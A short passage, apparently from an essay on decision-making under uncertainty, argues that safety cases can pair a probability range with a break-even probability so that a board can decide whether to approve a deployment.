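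Single probabilities have an advantage over sets, since someone who always maximises expected value with the same probability will never refuse both of Elga's bets. A safety case could offer some of the convenience of a single number by reporting the break-even probability next to the range. A board given a range of 0 to 0.005 and a break-even probability of 0.001 knows to approve the deployment only if it has good reason to rule out every probability above 0.001.
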